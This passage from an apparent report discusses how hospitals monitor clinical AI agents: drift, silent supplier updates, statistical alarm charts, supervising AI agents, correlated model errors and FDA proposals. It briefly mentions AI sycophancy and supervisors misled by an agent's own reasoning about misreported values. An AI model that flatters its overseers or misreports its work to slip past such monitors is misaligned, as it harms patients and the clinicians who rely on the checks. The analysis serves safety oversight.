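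Xu and colleagues cite this rise as an example of a model losing accuracy, but the original study did not measure accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Even correct alerts can overwhelm a ward. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses said there were too many.

Changes in medical practice and record-keeping can be harder to spot. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks, using the records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, the number of orders for two common blood tests changed, and the model became less accurate for several groups of patients. Its AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell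 by 0.12. But when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage, the researchers detected no shift, so it is hard to predict which changes will matter. Gallifant and colleagues gave new note templates as one reason for their agent's lower scores on later notes.

The supplier of a foundation model can change it without telling the companies that build on it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine used dated or numbered version names, but none published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model they were serving was the one in their safety reports. Fewer than half documented changes in the behaviour of existing versions. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while changing the model behind it across ten documented releases.

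An agent's developer can reduce this risk by choosing a fixed version of the model, which five of the nine companies documented as an option. The supplier may still change the safety filters or hidden instructions around that version, and will eventually retire it. For example, Anthropic stopped offering Claude 3 Haiku directly in April 2026, though Amazon's cloud service listed it until September.

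In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for unannounced model changes without inside access. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 model services from ten providers and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, or 0.86 per service per year, but none in OpenAI's 19 services. Of the four providers they asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. Some of the changes may have been harmless, because the method also reacts to new hardware.

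A change may also affect only some users. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that in October 2025, Grok 4's website gave scores from 10 to 92 on one prompt about ethnonationalist pseudo-science. Two weeks later, with no documented version change, the scores were all between 70 and 75. The average score through the developer API was the same both times, so a developer who tested only the API would have missed the change.

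An agent with memory can change without an update. In the lisinopril case, the agent's note omits the interacting drug, and the next encounter starts from that note. The closest documented parallel comes from retraining. When Subasri and colleagues updated their model with longer periods of training, it overfitted to the new data and lost some of what it had learned earlier (catastrophic forgetting).

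### When people's reactions hide errors

Clinicians' behaviour can also change while the agent stays the same. Suppose an agent sends 100 dangerous orders a month and clinicians correct 80 of them. A year later, they trust the agent more and correct only 50 of the 100. Dangerous orders that reach patients have risen from 20 to 50 a month, but a manager who tracks corrections will see a fall from 80 to 50 and may conclude that the agent has improved.

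Acting on good advice distorts the data in a different way. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. Without extra treatment, 80 of the 200 would deteriorate, but staff act on the warnings and prevent 60 of these cases.

| | Without extra treatment | After staff act on the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
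| Share of warnings that seem correct | 40% | 10% |
| Share of deteriorating patients who had a warning | 80% | 50% |

The model seems much worse than it is because it helped. If its developer retrains it on these records, the model may learn that patients like the 60 are at low risk, just as a model could learn that asthma protects people with pneumonia. Subasri and colleagues list such feedback loops among the risks of continually updating a model.

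An agent that decides which tests to order can remove the evidence of its own errors. If an update leads it to order half as many potassium tests, chosen more or less at random, the records will contain about half as many dangerous potassium levels, and its patients will seem healthier. A hospital could guard against this by testing a small random sample of patients whatever the agent decides.

### The monitoring loop

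To monitor an agent, a hospital has to choose which encounters to examine, find out whether the agent handled them correctly, and decide in advance what result will lead to action. For a prescribing agent, the available signals might include:

| Signal | Who or what judges it | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Patient mix, missing results, referral rate | Software | Hours |
| Answers to a fixed test set | Software, using known answers | Hours |
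| Orders that a pharmacist rejects | The pharmacist | Hours to days |
| A random sample of encounters | Physicians | Days to weeks |
| Hospital admissions and deaths | Clinicians who review the records | Weeks to months |

The earliest signals are the least informative about whether patients were harmed. The Toronto researchers had to wait up to two weeks to learn whether a prediction of death was right. When they updated the model, they used data from the previous 60 days to allow for delays in collecting and reporting outcomes.

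Greater autonomy can remove a source of labels. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that hospitals now check the quality of X-ray reports partly by auditing discrepancies, which they can't do if radiologists stop reading the images. They suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has called normal. Physicians could likewise review a random selection of an agent's renewals, though they may make the reviewer errors described for Utah. At least part of the selection has to be random, but physicians can review risky cases more often if they weight the results to correct for this, as with an enriched test set.

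There is no agreed rule for what should trigger action. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked companies and hospitals what leads them to evaluate a device more closely, how they define a decline in performance and how they respond to one. It noted that makers test many AI devices mainly on old data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. Comments closed on December 1, 2025, and the agency said the request did not propose a policy change.

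Until there is such a rule, a hospital can write its own. After a first alarm, physicians might read twice as many encounters for two weeks. After a confirmed dangerous order, the hospital might again require physician approval for that drug. The hospital also needs a way to switch the agent off quickly, as Michigan did with its sepsis alerts, and enough staff to do the agent's work while it is off.

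### A chart for rising error rates

A hospital that compares each month with the last will miss a gradual rise and overreact to chance. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence over several months. Suppose pharmacists normally reject 10 of an agent's 1,000 orders each month, and the hospital wants to know quickly if the number doubles to 20. Each month, it updates a score:

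*Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)*

Here xₜ is the number of rejected orders in month t, and k is the count at which the normal and doubled rates explain the month equally well. If rejections occur independently, a count of x is (L₁ ÷ L₀)ˣ × e^−(L₁ − L₀) times as likely at the higher rate L₁ as at the normal rate L₀. Setting this ratio to 1 and solving for x gives:

*k = (L₁ − L₀) ÷ ln(L₁ ÷ L₀)*

For a doubling from 10 to 20, k is 10 ÷ 0.693, or about 14.4. Months with more than 14.4 rejections raise the score, and months with fewer lower it. Suppose the hospital sets the alarm at a score of 5 and the true rate doubles at the start of month 4:

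| Month | Rejected orders | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 + 11 − 14.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 0 + 16 − 14.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.6 + 8 − 14.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 18 | 0 + 18 − 14.4 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 21 | 3.6 + 21 − 14.4 | 10.2 (alarm) |

The bad luck in month 2 soon disappears from the score, while the real change triggers an alarm in its second month. With this threshold, an alarm comes on average less than two months after the rate doubles, and a hospital whose rate never changes would have a false alarm about once every 17 years.

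Severe harms are much rarer than rejected orders. If the same agent causes severe harm in 1 of 10,000 encounters, its 1,000 encounters a month lead to 0.1 severe harms a month, or one every ten months. To look for a doubling to 0.2, the hospital sets k to 0.144. A threshold of 3 gives about one false alarm in 20 years, similar to before, but detecting the doubling takes more than three years on average. By then the agent will have caused about eight severe harms instead of the four expected at the original rate.

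These figures assume that the hospital learns of every harm. If physicians audit a random 10% of encounters, they find only a tenth of the harms, so the same chart takes about ten times as long, roughly 30 years. Lowering the threshold to 1 would cut the delay to about ten years, with a false alarm about every 25 years. But the alarm would then go off after any two harms found less than about six years apart, which is weak evidence for withdrawing an agent.

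Hospitals that use the same version of an agent can speed this up by pooling their data. A hundred hospitals of this size would have 10 severe harms a month between them and could detect a doubling in less than two months, plus the time it takes for injuries to appear and for staff to report them. Pooling works well for detecting a faulty update that reaches every hospital at once, but badly for a local problem, because if the rate doubles at only one of the hundred, the monthly total rises from 10 to 10.1.

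Regulators who accept less evidence before release in return for monitoring afterwards should expect delays of this kind for rare harms.

### False alarms from looking repeatedly

When nothing has changed, a test at the usual 5% significance level gives a false alarm one time in twenty. A hospital that runs such a test on each month's data therefore has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If it tracks twenty measures, it can expect about 12 false alarms from its 240 tests a year. Testing all the data collected so far, instead of each month separately, lowers the chance of a false alarm. But ten such tests at the 5% level still have about a 19% chance of producing at least one, and the chance continues to rise with further tests.

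Chauvin and colleagues' observations add up to about 375,000 hourly checks, so a 5% test would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms. They reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above the service's recent average and also large in absolute terms. This threshold prevents most false alarms but will miss small changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a trade-off between false alarms, missed changes and the cost of the queries.

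Sequential tests let people check the data as often as they like. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known one during the Second World War. One version multiplies together the likelihood ratios from each month. To test whether the rate has doubled from 10 to 20, the ratio for a month with x rejected orders is 2ˣ ÷ e¹⁰. If the rate hasn't changed, the product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the test began in month 4 of the example, the product would be about 12 after that month's 18 rejections and about 1,130 after the next month's 21, so the alarm would again come in month 5.

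This version works best when the hospital knows the date of a possible change, such as the day of an update, because the product becomes extremely small over a long period of normal results. After two years at the normal rate, the product would take about 20 months at the doubled rate to reach 20. The CUSUM avoids this delay because its score never falls below zero. However, it will eventually give a false alarm, so its designers specify the average time between false alarms instead of a 5% limit on the chance of one.

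Monitoring subgroups multiplies the number of tests again. If a hospital runs a separate chart for each of twenty patient groups, and each chart gives a false alarm every 17 years on average, the hospital will average more than one false alarm a year. Raising every threshold would make false alarms rarer but delay the detection of real drift in each group.

### Looking for shifts in the patients

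Because harms accumulate so slowly, hospitals need earlier signals. An input-shift detector compares recent patients with earlier ones without needing their outcomes. Subasri and colleagues ran both groups through a model and tested whether the distributions of its predictions differed. They found shifts related to age, admission from a nursing home, and hospital type (academic or community), but not sex. They detected no shift over the COVID-19 period as a whole, but a 14-day moving window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave. A detector can therefore miss a short disruption if it averages over too long a period.

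Subasri and colleagues also report that updating the model whenever the detector raised an alarm increased its AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it unchanged (P = 0.007). This is hard to believe. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model could have scored no more than 0.56, which is close to guessing. Yet the paper reports AUCs from 0.75 to 0.87 for patients with various diagnoses, and no overall shift during the pandemic. The figure may be a misprint, perhaps for 0.044. The study is reasonable evidence that hospitals can detect changes before outcomes are known, but its main figure for the benefit of retraining is not reliable.

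A shift detector can detect only changes in the data it receives. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained on COVID-19 patients before vaccines existed, which would greatly overestimate the risk of death after most people had been vaccinated. If the images look the same and the detector doesn't receive the patients' vaccination status, it may find no change. It also can't detect a new version of the foundation model if it monitors only patient data. Many of the shifts it finds will be harmless, so someone has to investigate each one.

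### Rerunning a fixed test set

A fixed test set is better suited to detecting a supplier's update, because the cases stay the same and any lasting change in the results must come from the agent or its tools. Suppose a hospital keeps 500 archived encounters with known correct actions. If an update breaks the agent's handling of 5% of cases, about 25 will fail. But if it raises the rate of a dangerous error from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that the error won't appear in any of the 500.

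Random variation also complicates the comparison. If the agent varied as much between runs as the model in the ClinSeekAgent experiments, 40 to 100 of the 500 results would differ even without an update. Testers therefore need to save results from several runs of the old version as a baseline before the supplier retires it.

Running a large test set every day may be too expensive, but a cheap check can show when the full set is worth running. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that their single-letter query would cost $0.14 a year per model if sent every hour, compared with $332 for a set of 100 mathematics questions. In their experiments on small models, the query was at least as good at detecting changes. But only 23% of the services they could reach on one large platform returned the probabilities that the method needs. The query also tests only the model, so a hospital would still have to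 ask the agent's developer about changes to instructions and tools.

Contracts can also hinder testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine suppliers either prohibit benchmarking or restrict competitive uses broadly enough to discourage it. The restrictions on competitive uses may not affect a hospital, since it is not a competitor, but it should still secure the right to test in its contract.

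Fixed test sets become less useful over time. Treatment guidelines change, and the set contains no patients who have a new disease or take a new drug. A developer who sees the results often enough may also improve the agent on those cases without improving it elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly and keeping some of them private.

### Near misses and unusual behaviour

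Near misses are errors that somebody catches before they cause harm, such as the orders that the pharmacists rejected. Counting these instead of severe harms reduced the delay in the earlier example from more than three years to less than two months. This helps only if the agent's errors lead to harm about as often as before. If near misses fall, the agent may have improved, or the pharmacists may have stopped checking carefully. The hospital can find out which by planting a few known errors.

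A behavioural baseline is a record of what the agent usually does, such as how often it refers patients or orders tests. A hospital can look for departures from it without deciding whether the agent was right. Doctronic's agent in Utah referred 28% of requests to a physician in its first five months. If that share rose to 33% over 1,000 requests, the difference would be about 3.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The cause could be a model update, sicker patients or a broken connection to the pharmacy database. Epic's sepsis alerts were a similar signal, showing within weeks that something had changed but not whether the model had become less accurate.

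A baseline can also miss a dangerous change. If an update leads the agent to refer more healthy patients and fewer patients with weak kidneys, the overall referral rate may stay at 28%. Separate baselines for high-risk groups would reveal this but would also produce more false alarms.

### Incident reports and supervising agents

Incident reports cost little to collect, but staff file few of them. If staff reported 5% of severe harms, a hospital whose agent caused one every ten months would receive a report about every 17 years. Nash and colleagues expect such reports to be insufficient for autonomous AI because reporting rates for medical devices are typically low.

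Reports work better for problems that staff experience directly. Michigan's nurses noticed the excess sepsis alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts within four weeks of its first COVID-19 admission. One detailed report can also reveal a type of error that nobody had thought to count. Hospitals should therefore investigate each report but not use the number of reports to estimate the harm rate.

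A supervising AI agent, like the one planned for ADVOCATE, can read every encounter, so it avoids the tenfold delay that comes from auditing only 10% of them. But it may miss the same problems as the agent it supervises, and it can also drift. If an update makes the supervisor stricter, the number of flags will rise even though the supervised agent's behaviour is the same. After every update, the hospital can check for this by rerunning the supervisor on old encounters with known errors.

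Physicians also have to confirm the flags before anyone adds them to a chart of dangerous errors, because even ten false flags a month would hide a rise in severe errors from 0.1 to 0.2 a month.

### How many hospitals monitor their AI

Most American hospitals with predictive AI say they monitor it, though often not all of it. In the American Hospital Association's 2024 technology survey, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their record systems. Of those hospitals, 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after deployment, and 18% didn't know whether they had. So about 56% of all hospitals both used such models and had evaluated or monitored at least some of them.

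Monitoring most models is less common. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) uses the same survey but a broader group of hospitals with predictive models, and reports that 53.3% monitored most or all of them after deployment. The hospitals that did this were only slightly more likely than the others to have already adopted generative AI (40.4% against 39.4%). Among hospitals that did not evaluate most of their predictive models for accuracy or bias, or monitor most of them after deployment, 28% were already using generative AI.

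The answers are self-reported, about half of the hospitals surveyed responded, and "monitoring" could mean anything from a daily chart to a single check. The answers also concern models that predict risks. Most of these models are easier to monitor than agents because they give a single score that staff can later compare with an outcome.

Hospitals have since adopted newer tools quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025 and 32% had a chatbot for patients. They did not report how many hospitals monitor these systems.

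## Limiting the agent by design and arguing for safety from its structure

Developers who cannot collect enough encounters to show that an agent's harms are rare can restrict what the agent can do. For example, if it cannot choose a dose, they do not have to measure how often it would choose a lethal one. In a bounded design, ordinary software makes the high-risk decisions and a language model only conducts the conversation.

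### UpDoc's insulin software

UpDoc, a product that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, works this way. The FDA (2025) cleared it on December 23, 2025 (K253281). The maker had to show that UpDoc was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator already on the market.

With UpDoc, a clinician first chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports blood sugar, meals, doses taken and symptoms by keypad, chat or voice. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists a Conversation Service and a separate Clinical Service, and the next dose depends only on the clinician's protocol. Neither FDA document uses the term "language model", but the law firm McGuireWoods reports that the company describes UpDoc as the first medical device software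 with patient-facing language models.

Suppose the protocol raises the dose by 10% when the average morning blood sugar is above 130. A patient on 20 units with an average of 170 moves to 22 units. Testers can cover this rule and the twelve-month rule for kidney tests with a few cases each. UpDoc also supports only 14 insulins, limits each change to 20% unless the clinician sets another limit, and spaces increases 3 to 10 days apart. If a patient reports a symptom that the protocol does not list, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. This rule is especially useful because it covers symptoms nobody thought of.

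The company did no clinical testing. It submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests. The FDA also approved a plan for later changes, under which the dosing logic must stay deterministic (the same inputs always give the same dose). This is good evidence about the calculation, but the public documents don't report how often the conversation software records a wrong number.

The calculator would not catch such an error. If a patient reports 118 and the software records 180, the protocol may raise a dose that was already right. The 20% limit keeps a single wrong increase small, but four such increases would double the dose (1.2⁴ is about 2.07). At three-day intervals that would take nine days, unless the dose reached the clinician's maximum first. Patients can avoid misheard readings by linking a glucose meter, but a meter does not record symptoms. If a patient mentions feeling "a bit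 shaky" and the software does not record this as a symptom, it will not lock.

### Closed lists, hard stops and escalation

Other limits have similar gaps:

| Limit | What testers can list | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed protocol | Every threshold and dose change | Whether the inputs are true and the protocol suits the patient |
| Closed drug list, as in Utah | Every drug the agent can order | Other drugs the patient takes |
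| Hard stop | Every condition that forces the agent to stop | Whether the agent learns of the condition |
| Mandatory escalation | Every event that requires a clinician | How many referrals are needless, and whether anyone responds in time |

When records are missing, developers must choose between missing dangerous cases and referring patients needlessly. Suppose 50 of 10,000 patients who request a renewal have dangerously high potassium, and 30% of all patients have no recent test. A hard stop for high potassium would miss about 15 of the 50. Also stopping every renewal without a recent test would catch those 15 but refer 3,000 patients, or 200 for each dangerous case. The FDA's 2026 discussion paper treats excessive escalation as a failure too, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). UpDoc's lock has the same drawback, since a patient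 who mentions a sore knee might trigger it.

Closed lists also become long when the disease is complicated. Atman Health's heart-failure system uses a language model to read records and talk to patients, and a deterministic engine to make clinical decisions. Hodson reports that the engine contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria, 9,600 pairings of drugs with conditions, and 6,900 schedules for adjusting doses. Testers can check each criterion, but checking combinations is harder because 9,000 criteria form about 40 million pairs. The language model can also misread a record and give the engine a wrong fact.

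According to ARPA-H, UpDoc's ADVOCATE agent will have a rules system, built by clinicians, that checks every proposed action against approved protocols before the agent carries it out. This check can block a forbidden action, but it may let through a permitted one that is wrong for the patient, such as renewing lisinopril for someone whose record doesn't show that they also take spironolactone.

### What formal verification can prove

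Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of testing on samples. AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR* describes how Panagiotis Kouvaros of the company Safe Intelligence applies it to models that read medical images. He takes a test image and defines a range of changes to it, such as in brightness, contrast or noise. The method either proves that the model's output stays the same for every image in that range or produces a counterexample.

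A toy model shows how a proof can cover infinitely many images. Suppose the model computes a score of 2a − b from two pixel values and reports disease if the score is above zero. If a can vary from 0.4 to 0.6 and b from 0.1 to 0.3, the lowest possible score is 0.8 − 0.3, or 0.5, so the model reports disease for every combination in the range. Real models have millions of such steps, and the calculated range of outputs tends to widen from step to step, which makes proofs harder.

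A proof of this kind shows that small changes to an image won't change the model's answer, but that answer can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model reads correctly and for which the proof succeeds. If a model reads 940 of 1,000 images correctly and the proof succeeds for 800 of those, its accuracy is 94% and its robust accuracy is 80%. The proofs cover only small changes to those 800 images, and the next patient's scan may differ from all of them by more than that.

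Open conversation has no comparable range because patients can describe the same problem in countless ways. Kouvaros points out that agents also retrieve outside data, keep context over long tasks and behave differently between runs. His group instead builds difficult test cases for agents from clinical protocols and decision rules.

Bounded designs restore some of the benefit, because engineers can prove properties of a small deterministic program. For an insulin calculator, they could prove that no sequence of inputs produces a dose above the clinician's maximum.

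### Two checks that fail together

Hospitals can also add a second check but, as with an agent and its AI supervisor, they can multiply the two miss rates only if the checks fail independently. Some misses may have a common cause, such as a missing record. If each check misses a share p of dangerous orders, and a share s of those misses has a common cause:

*chance that both miss = s × p + ((1 − s) × p)²*

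For two checks that each miss 1%, this gives:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Dangerous orders that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 930 |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 |

When a tenth of the misses are shared, the second check is about a tenth as effective as it would be if the checks failed independently. A third check that shares those misses barely helps, lowering the combined miss rate from 1 in 930 to about 1 in 1,000.

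Checks can fail together even if nothing connects them, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose two separate checks each miss 0.1% of dangerous orders in the easy 90% of cases and 9.1% in the hard 10%. Each misses 1% on average. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same order about 1 time in 10,000, but here both miss about 1 in 1,200, almost all of them hard cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites an experiment in which Knight and Leveson (1986) ran 27 independently developed versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

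### How often AI models share mistakes

Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two of the 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

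Medical cases show a similar pattern. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 32 real cases, mostly in orthopaedics. All seven failed the same 11 cases, compared with about six expected if systems with the same individual scores failed independently. Doctors chose the cases to mislead AI, so the results overstate how often models fail in ordinary practice.

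Forecasting errors are weaker evidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so some of this correlation would exist even between independent forecasters.

Adding models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were worth only two independent ones. By the earlier formula for clustered encounters, this would happen if their errors had a correlation of about 0.44. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. A hospital could send a case to a clinician whenever the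 models disagree, instead of taking a vote, although 15 models would disagree often.

A more independent checker can still let more dangerous orders through if it misses more of them. In the example where a tenth of misses were shared, 1 in 930 dangerous orders got past both checks. Replacing one check with a fully independent one that misses 15% would raise this to about 1 in 670. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) also explains that lower error correlation does not necessarily reduce the errors two models share.

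The most encouraging result comes from combining AI judges with rules. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) took correct records of agents' work and inserted 416 errors, such as a wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory test. A rule-based checker caught 71% of them, a majority of six AI judges caught 87%, and the two methods together caught 97%. This is close to the 96% expected if the methods failed independently, so there is no sign that they tended to miss the same errors.

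This may be because the rules could use the full patient record, while the judges had only what the agent had retrieved. A different type of model may not be enough, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of AI judge made correlated errors. Ghafouri's result covers only eight kinds of inserted error, and rules written for those errors may miss others.

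When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of correct cases and could not distinguish them from faulty ones. When they also saw the agent's actions and the record system's responses, false alarms fell to about 7%. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it made the judges worse at noticing misreported values. A supervisor should therefore check the original data rather than rely on the agent's explanation.

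### People who trust the AI too much

In principle, a clinician is a more independent check than another model. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled physicians' errors. But a reviewer who sees the agent's answer first may accept it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms that came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

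Clinicians can also trust AI too little, as some may have done with the red alerts at Penda. Guidance from the University of York recommends teaching staff about AI's limitations and keeping up their clinical skills, so that they can take over when a system fails. A hospital could also ask reviewers to make their own decision before they see the agent's, but this loses much of the time the agent was meant to save.

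### ADVOCATE's supervisory agent

ADVOCATE relies heavily on a supervisory AI agent to check its heart agent. ADVOCATE's manager, Haider Warraich, considers the supervisor harder to build than the heart agent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. The supervisor will read what patients tell the heart agent and assess the risk and uncertainty of what that agent proposes to decide which actions need human review. If the heart agent's clinical reasoning deteriorates, the supervisor is to trigger a hard stop and switch it to a safe mode.

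ARPA-H requires developers to train the supervisor independently of the heart agent, partly to reduce "AI sycophancy". This should remove some causes of failure that the two agents would otherwise share. But the programme excludes building foundation models from scratch, so both agents will use existing models, possibly the same one.

Stanford's design has three stages: a filter for unusual cases, a set of rules, and an agent that investigates in depth and gives reasons for each finding. The rules and an AI model may miss different errors, as in Ghafouri's study. But if only cases flagged by the earlier stages reach the agent, it will never see a dangerous order that looks routine.

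The supervisor's target for judging the heart agent's accuracy is above 85% in the first year and above 95% in the second. Suppose 95% means that it catches 95% of serious errors and clears 95% of correct actions, while the heart agent makes serious errors in 3% of actions, its own second-year limit. For 10,000 actions:

| | Sent to a clinician | Allowed to proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors (300) | 285 | 15 |
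| Correct actions (9,700) | 485 | 9,215 |

Clinicians would review 770 actions, and 15 serious errors would reach patients. If the agent took one action in each of 92 million encounters a year, clinicians would review about 7 million actions and 138,000 serious errors would reach patients, though most might cause no severe harm.

To show that the supervisor misses fewer than 1% of the heart agent's dangerous errors, evaluators need to see it catch 299 of them in a row. If the heart agent makes one such error in every 100 encounters, collecting 299 takes about 30,000 encounters, as many as a direct test of a 1-in-10,000 harm rate. Simulation can supply the errors faster, provided they resemble the real ones.

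### Safety cases

Developers of bounded systems need a way to combine proofs, tests and clinical judgement. A safety case is a structured argument that breaks the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use into smaller claims, and links each one to evidence. Part of a safety case for an insulin agent might be:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The dose never exceeds the clinician's limits | Proof about the dosing code | The hospital runs the same code |
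| The agent misrecords fewer than 1 in 1,000 readings | 3,000 recordings without an error | Test patients speak like real ones |
| At most 1 in 20 misrecorded readings causes severe harm | Simulated doses and clinicians' judgement | Errors do not repeat in the same patient |

Together, the last two claims imply that misrecorded readings cause severe harm in fewer than 1 in 20,000 encounters. Showing this directly would take about 60,000 encounters without such a harm. The argument needs only 3,000 recordings, but it depends on the 1 in 20 figure. If the agent repeatedly mishears one patient's accent, the wrong increases can add up, and that figure may be far too low.

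Researchers at the University of York have developed methods for building these arguments. One method, AMLAS, covers components that use machine learning and has six stages, from defining the component's role to deploying it. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2021), Jia, Lawton and colleagues applied a safety case to a model that recommends drug doses. They identified sudden changes in the dose of drugs that raise blood pressure as a major hazard, changed the model's design to reduce them, and presented the results as evidence in the safety case.

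AMLAS also calls for developers to provide evidence about a model's training data. A company that rents a foundation model usually cannot provide this, so its safety case will have a gap unless the supplier helps or the design keeps the model out of safety-critical decisions.

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA and worked on the 27-version experiment, warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006, for example, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that its safety case had missed the hazards involved, and that the people preparing it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

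Defenders reply that a written argument lets critics challenge its assumptions. A critic of the insulin case can see the 1 in 20 figure and ask what happens when errors repeat, which would be harder if the company had submitted only test results. This is a good reply if someone does challenge the assumptions. A regulator could pay a separate team to look for ways the agent might injure patients despite the argument, and require the developer to answer each one before release.

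## Assessing competence as with clinicians: the FDA's 2026 discussion paper

A safety case is easiest to build when ordinary software makes the dangerous decisions. For devices that rely more on a generative model, the FDA is considering an approach closer to how doctors are assessed. It published the idea in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on August 18, 2026, and took comments until October 19.

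This is a discussion paper, so it sets no policy and does not specify what evidence companies should submit. The FDA also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the main guidance documents took years to arrive after a similar paper on AI in 2019.

### The risk grid

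The FDA faces the same difficulty as the testers who try to list an agent's behaviours. It recognises that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Medical schools assess students' competence without testing them on every situation, and the agency proposes to do the same with devices, demanding more evidence when the risk is higher.

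It would judge risk on two scales. One is how independently the software acts, from giving general information, through advice that directs someone to act and actions under a clinician's supervision, to fully autonomous action. The other is how badly a wrong output could hurt the patient. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring medical software to market, lists some of the FDA's examples:

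| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advises the patient | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts on its own | Antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make directive advice less directive. A chat that begins with general information can turn into instructions after several messages, so the FDA would look at whole, realistic conversations. ADVOCATE's heart agent would fall near the riskiest corner of the grid, because it is meant to change prescriptions on its own for patients who can die from a wrong dose.

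Covington points out that the FDA does not specify how much evidence each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but warns against sharp boundaries. If a small change in description greatly reduced the evidence required, companies would design their products around the boundary instead of the risk. The Chamber represents device makers and model developers, who would benefit from lighter rules, but the concern is reasonable.

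### Ten things to examine

Before a device reaches patients, its developer would put it through benchmarking, which here means standard tests outside clinical care. The developer would have to test the finished product, with its instructions, tools and safeguards, because results for the foundation model alone say little about it. The FDA proposes ten elements, and developers would choose among them according to the intended use. In the lisinopril renewal, they might lead to checks like these:

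| Element | What a tester might check |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Does the agent refer the patient if she mentions palpitations? |
| Staying within its task | Does it refuse if she presses it for sleeping pills? |
| Handling uncertainty | Does it treat a 14-month-old potassium result as out of date? |
| Clinical knowledge | Does it know that spironolactone also raises potassium? |
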